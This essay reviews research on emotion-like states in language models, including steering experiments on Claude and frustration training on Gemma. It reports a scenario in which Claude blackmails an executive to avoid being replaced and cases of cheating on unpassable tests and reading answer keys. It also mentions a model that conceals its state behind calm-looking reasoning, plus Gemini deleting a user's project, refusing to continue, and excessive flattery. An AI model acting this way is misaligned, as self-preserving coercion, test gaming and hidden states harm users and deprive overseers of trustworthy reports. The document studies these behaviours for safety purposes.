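Sounding frustrated matters more if it comes with worse behaviour. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that repeated rejection also made Gemma 3 27B more likely to break rules, raising the rate at which it read an answer key by 38 percentage points. But repeated rejection is also evidence that honest attempts are failing, which could be a reason to look for the answers whether or not the model is frustrated.

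Jhaveri and colleagues partly addressed this by training a version of Gemma on its own narrated solutions. Given the same history of rejection, the trained version showed less frustration and broke fewer rules, so information about past failures can't fully explain the original model's behaviour. But the training may have taught the model to persevere as well as made it less frustrated. Jhaveri and colleagues call their results preliminary.

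### Changing the internal representations

To find out whether an internal state affects behaviour, researchers can change the state directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from happiness to desperation. As the model processed the stories, they recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. For each emotion they calculated

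emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

The researchers also removed some patterns that appeared in unemotional text. The resulting vectors seem to respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user told the model how much Tylenol he had taken, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the number changed.

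The researchers then steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector while it worked. In one test, Claude played an email assistant at a company that was about to replace it. It could read emails showing that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The table shows how often Claude blackmailed him.

| Change to the model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
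| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

The changes were small, about 5% of the usual size of the model's internal activity. The situation itself stayed the same, so the results are strong evidence that these states can influence a choice. However, Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

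A little anger made the model blackmail more often. With a lot of anger, it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. This resembles the difference between bias and flooding. The researchers think extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. That may be right, but a large enough change to a model's activity could disrupt planning whatever emotion it represented.

Reducing nervousness also made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed fewer moral reservations. This fits the evidence that people with blunted emotions sometimes behave worse. Both happiness and sadness made blackmail less common, so whether an emotion is positive or negative doesn't by itself predict its effect.

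Desperation also led to cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when they strongly suppressed desperation, and in about 70% when they strongly increased it. In one of these tasks, a version steered towards desperation cheated while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

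Steering can show what a state can do, but not how often it has that effect in ordinary use. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, but this is a correlation across six prompts. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that natural states tend to be weaker than steered ones. In one study they describe, steering models along a "pain direction" raised the rate of harmful choices from at most 4% to between 25% and 75%. But when the researchers activated the same direction by describing situations, without steering, the model never chose the harmful option.

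Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the effects may differ in newer ones. There is a little evidence of emotional patterns in one later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Soligo and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model found signs of distress in both its text and its internal activity in specific cases of conflicted reasoning.

### Whether these states are emotions

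Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this is too strong, even though it isn't a claim about feelings. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that an emotion has to interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise how the mind works in response. When a person is frightened, for example, her attention narrows, her decisions speed up and she gets ready to run, and these changes last for the whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude's emotion vectors influence what it writes much as any other part of the context does, without reorganising how the model works.

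They also doubt that finding one consistent vector for fear is evidence of fear. In people, the same emotion can produce quite different brain activity on different occasions, so a consistent vector seems to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a related objection. A model can represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, and since the model uses that representation to predict text, changing it will change the text. To show that the system itself has emotions, researchers would need to find states that track the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain.

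Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' findings support these critics. The vectors respond to the emotions of the user and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. They also track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting mood. But the model has access to earlier parts of a conversation, so it may not need to store a mood to act consistently.

The claim that nothing is reorganised seems too strong. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured what Claude wrote and chose, so they could easily have missed changes in how it processed information. A model that reasons in writing can also take more or fewer steps before it answers. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a study by Han and colleagues in which steering a model along one direction changed its confidence, how often it backtracked and how often it refused harmless requests, all at once. These simultaneous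 changes are closer to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for, although Han and colleagues had to impose them from outside.

The dispute has little bearing on whether such states can distort a decision. If the concept of desperation makes an assistant three times as likely to blackmail someone, its users have a problem whatever we call the state. Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave open the separate question of whether Claude feels anything, which steering experiments can't settle.

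### What developers say they want

Developers want their models to sound warm, but they also try to correct emotional excesses. Ibrahim and colleagues report that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints of excessive flattery. In August 2025, Google told Business Insider that it was working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing comments.

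Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who can disagree honestly and kindly. This is difficult because, in their experiments, steering Claude towards calm made it less likely to blackmail or cheat but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Claude normally expressed polite doubt when a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, but called his ability "a profound gift" when steered towards love. Steering away from love or calm made it harsher. With calm strongly suppressed, it swore at him and told him to see a psychiatrist immediately.

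Anthropic also proposes three broader measures. Developers could monitor the vectors and examine a model's output more closely when the desperation vector becomes more active. They could favour models that express emotional influences openly over models that conceal them. They could also include more examples of people staying composed under pressure in the training text. Anthropic presents these as possibilities and doesn't say that its products already use them.

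### Whether to suppress emotional expression

Language models' emotional outbursts are worth reducing. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from expressions of despair, and outbursts can be accompanied by damage to the user's work. Soligo and colleagues mention reports of Gemini deleting a user's entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. In their tests, Gemini Flash sometimes refused to continue after repeated rejection. Emotional language can also lead people to trust a model too much or become attached to it.

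The main argument against suppression is that it might hide the state without removing it. If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes that it is desperate, the model may learn to leave this out while remaining just as likely to cheat, and the developer would lose a useful warning. Sofroniew and colleagues add that learning to conceal one thing may make a model less honest about other things.

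Their programming experiment shows that a model can write calm text while in a strong internal state. It doesn't show that training causes concealment, because the researchers imposed the state themselves. The closest test of that used Gemma. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Soligo and colleagues estimated Gemma's emotional activity from its middle layers. They found that their training had reduced this activity, even while the model was reading highly frustrated replies. The training also failed when it could change only the later layers, which suggests that it did more than edit the final wording. It therefore seems to have reduced Gemma's internal state as well as its expression. Soligo and colleagues worry that a more capable model could be better at hiding such a state.

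A model can also become too calm. If someone writes that he has taken a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the model should respond urgently, and training that suppressed every sign of fear might weaken that urgency. So the frequency of emotional language is a poor target on its own. A developer who wants to stop Gemma's outbursts should also check that its internal activity has changed, that it doesn't cheat more often when it fails, and that it still responds urgently to an overdose.
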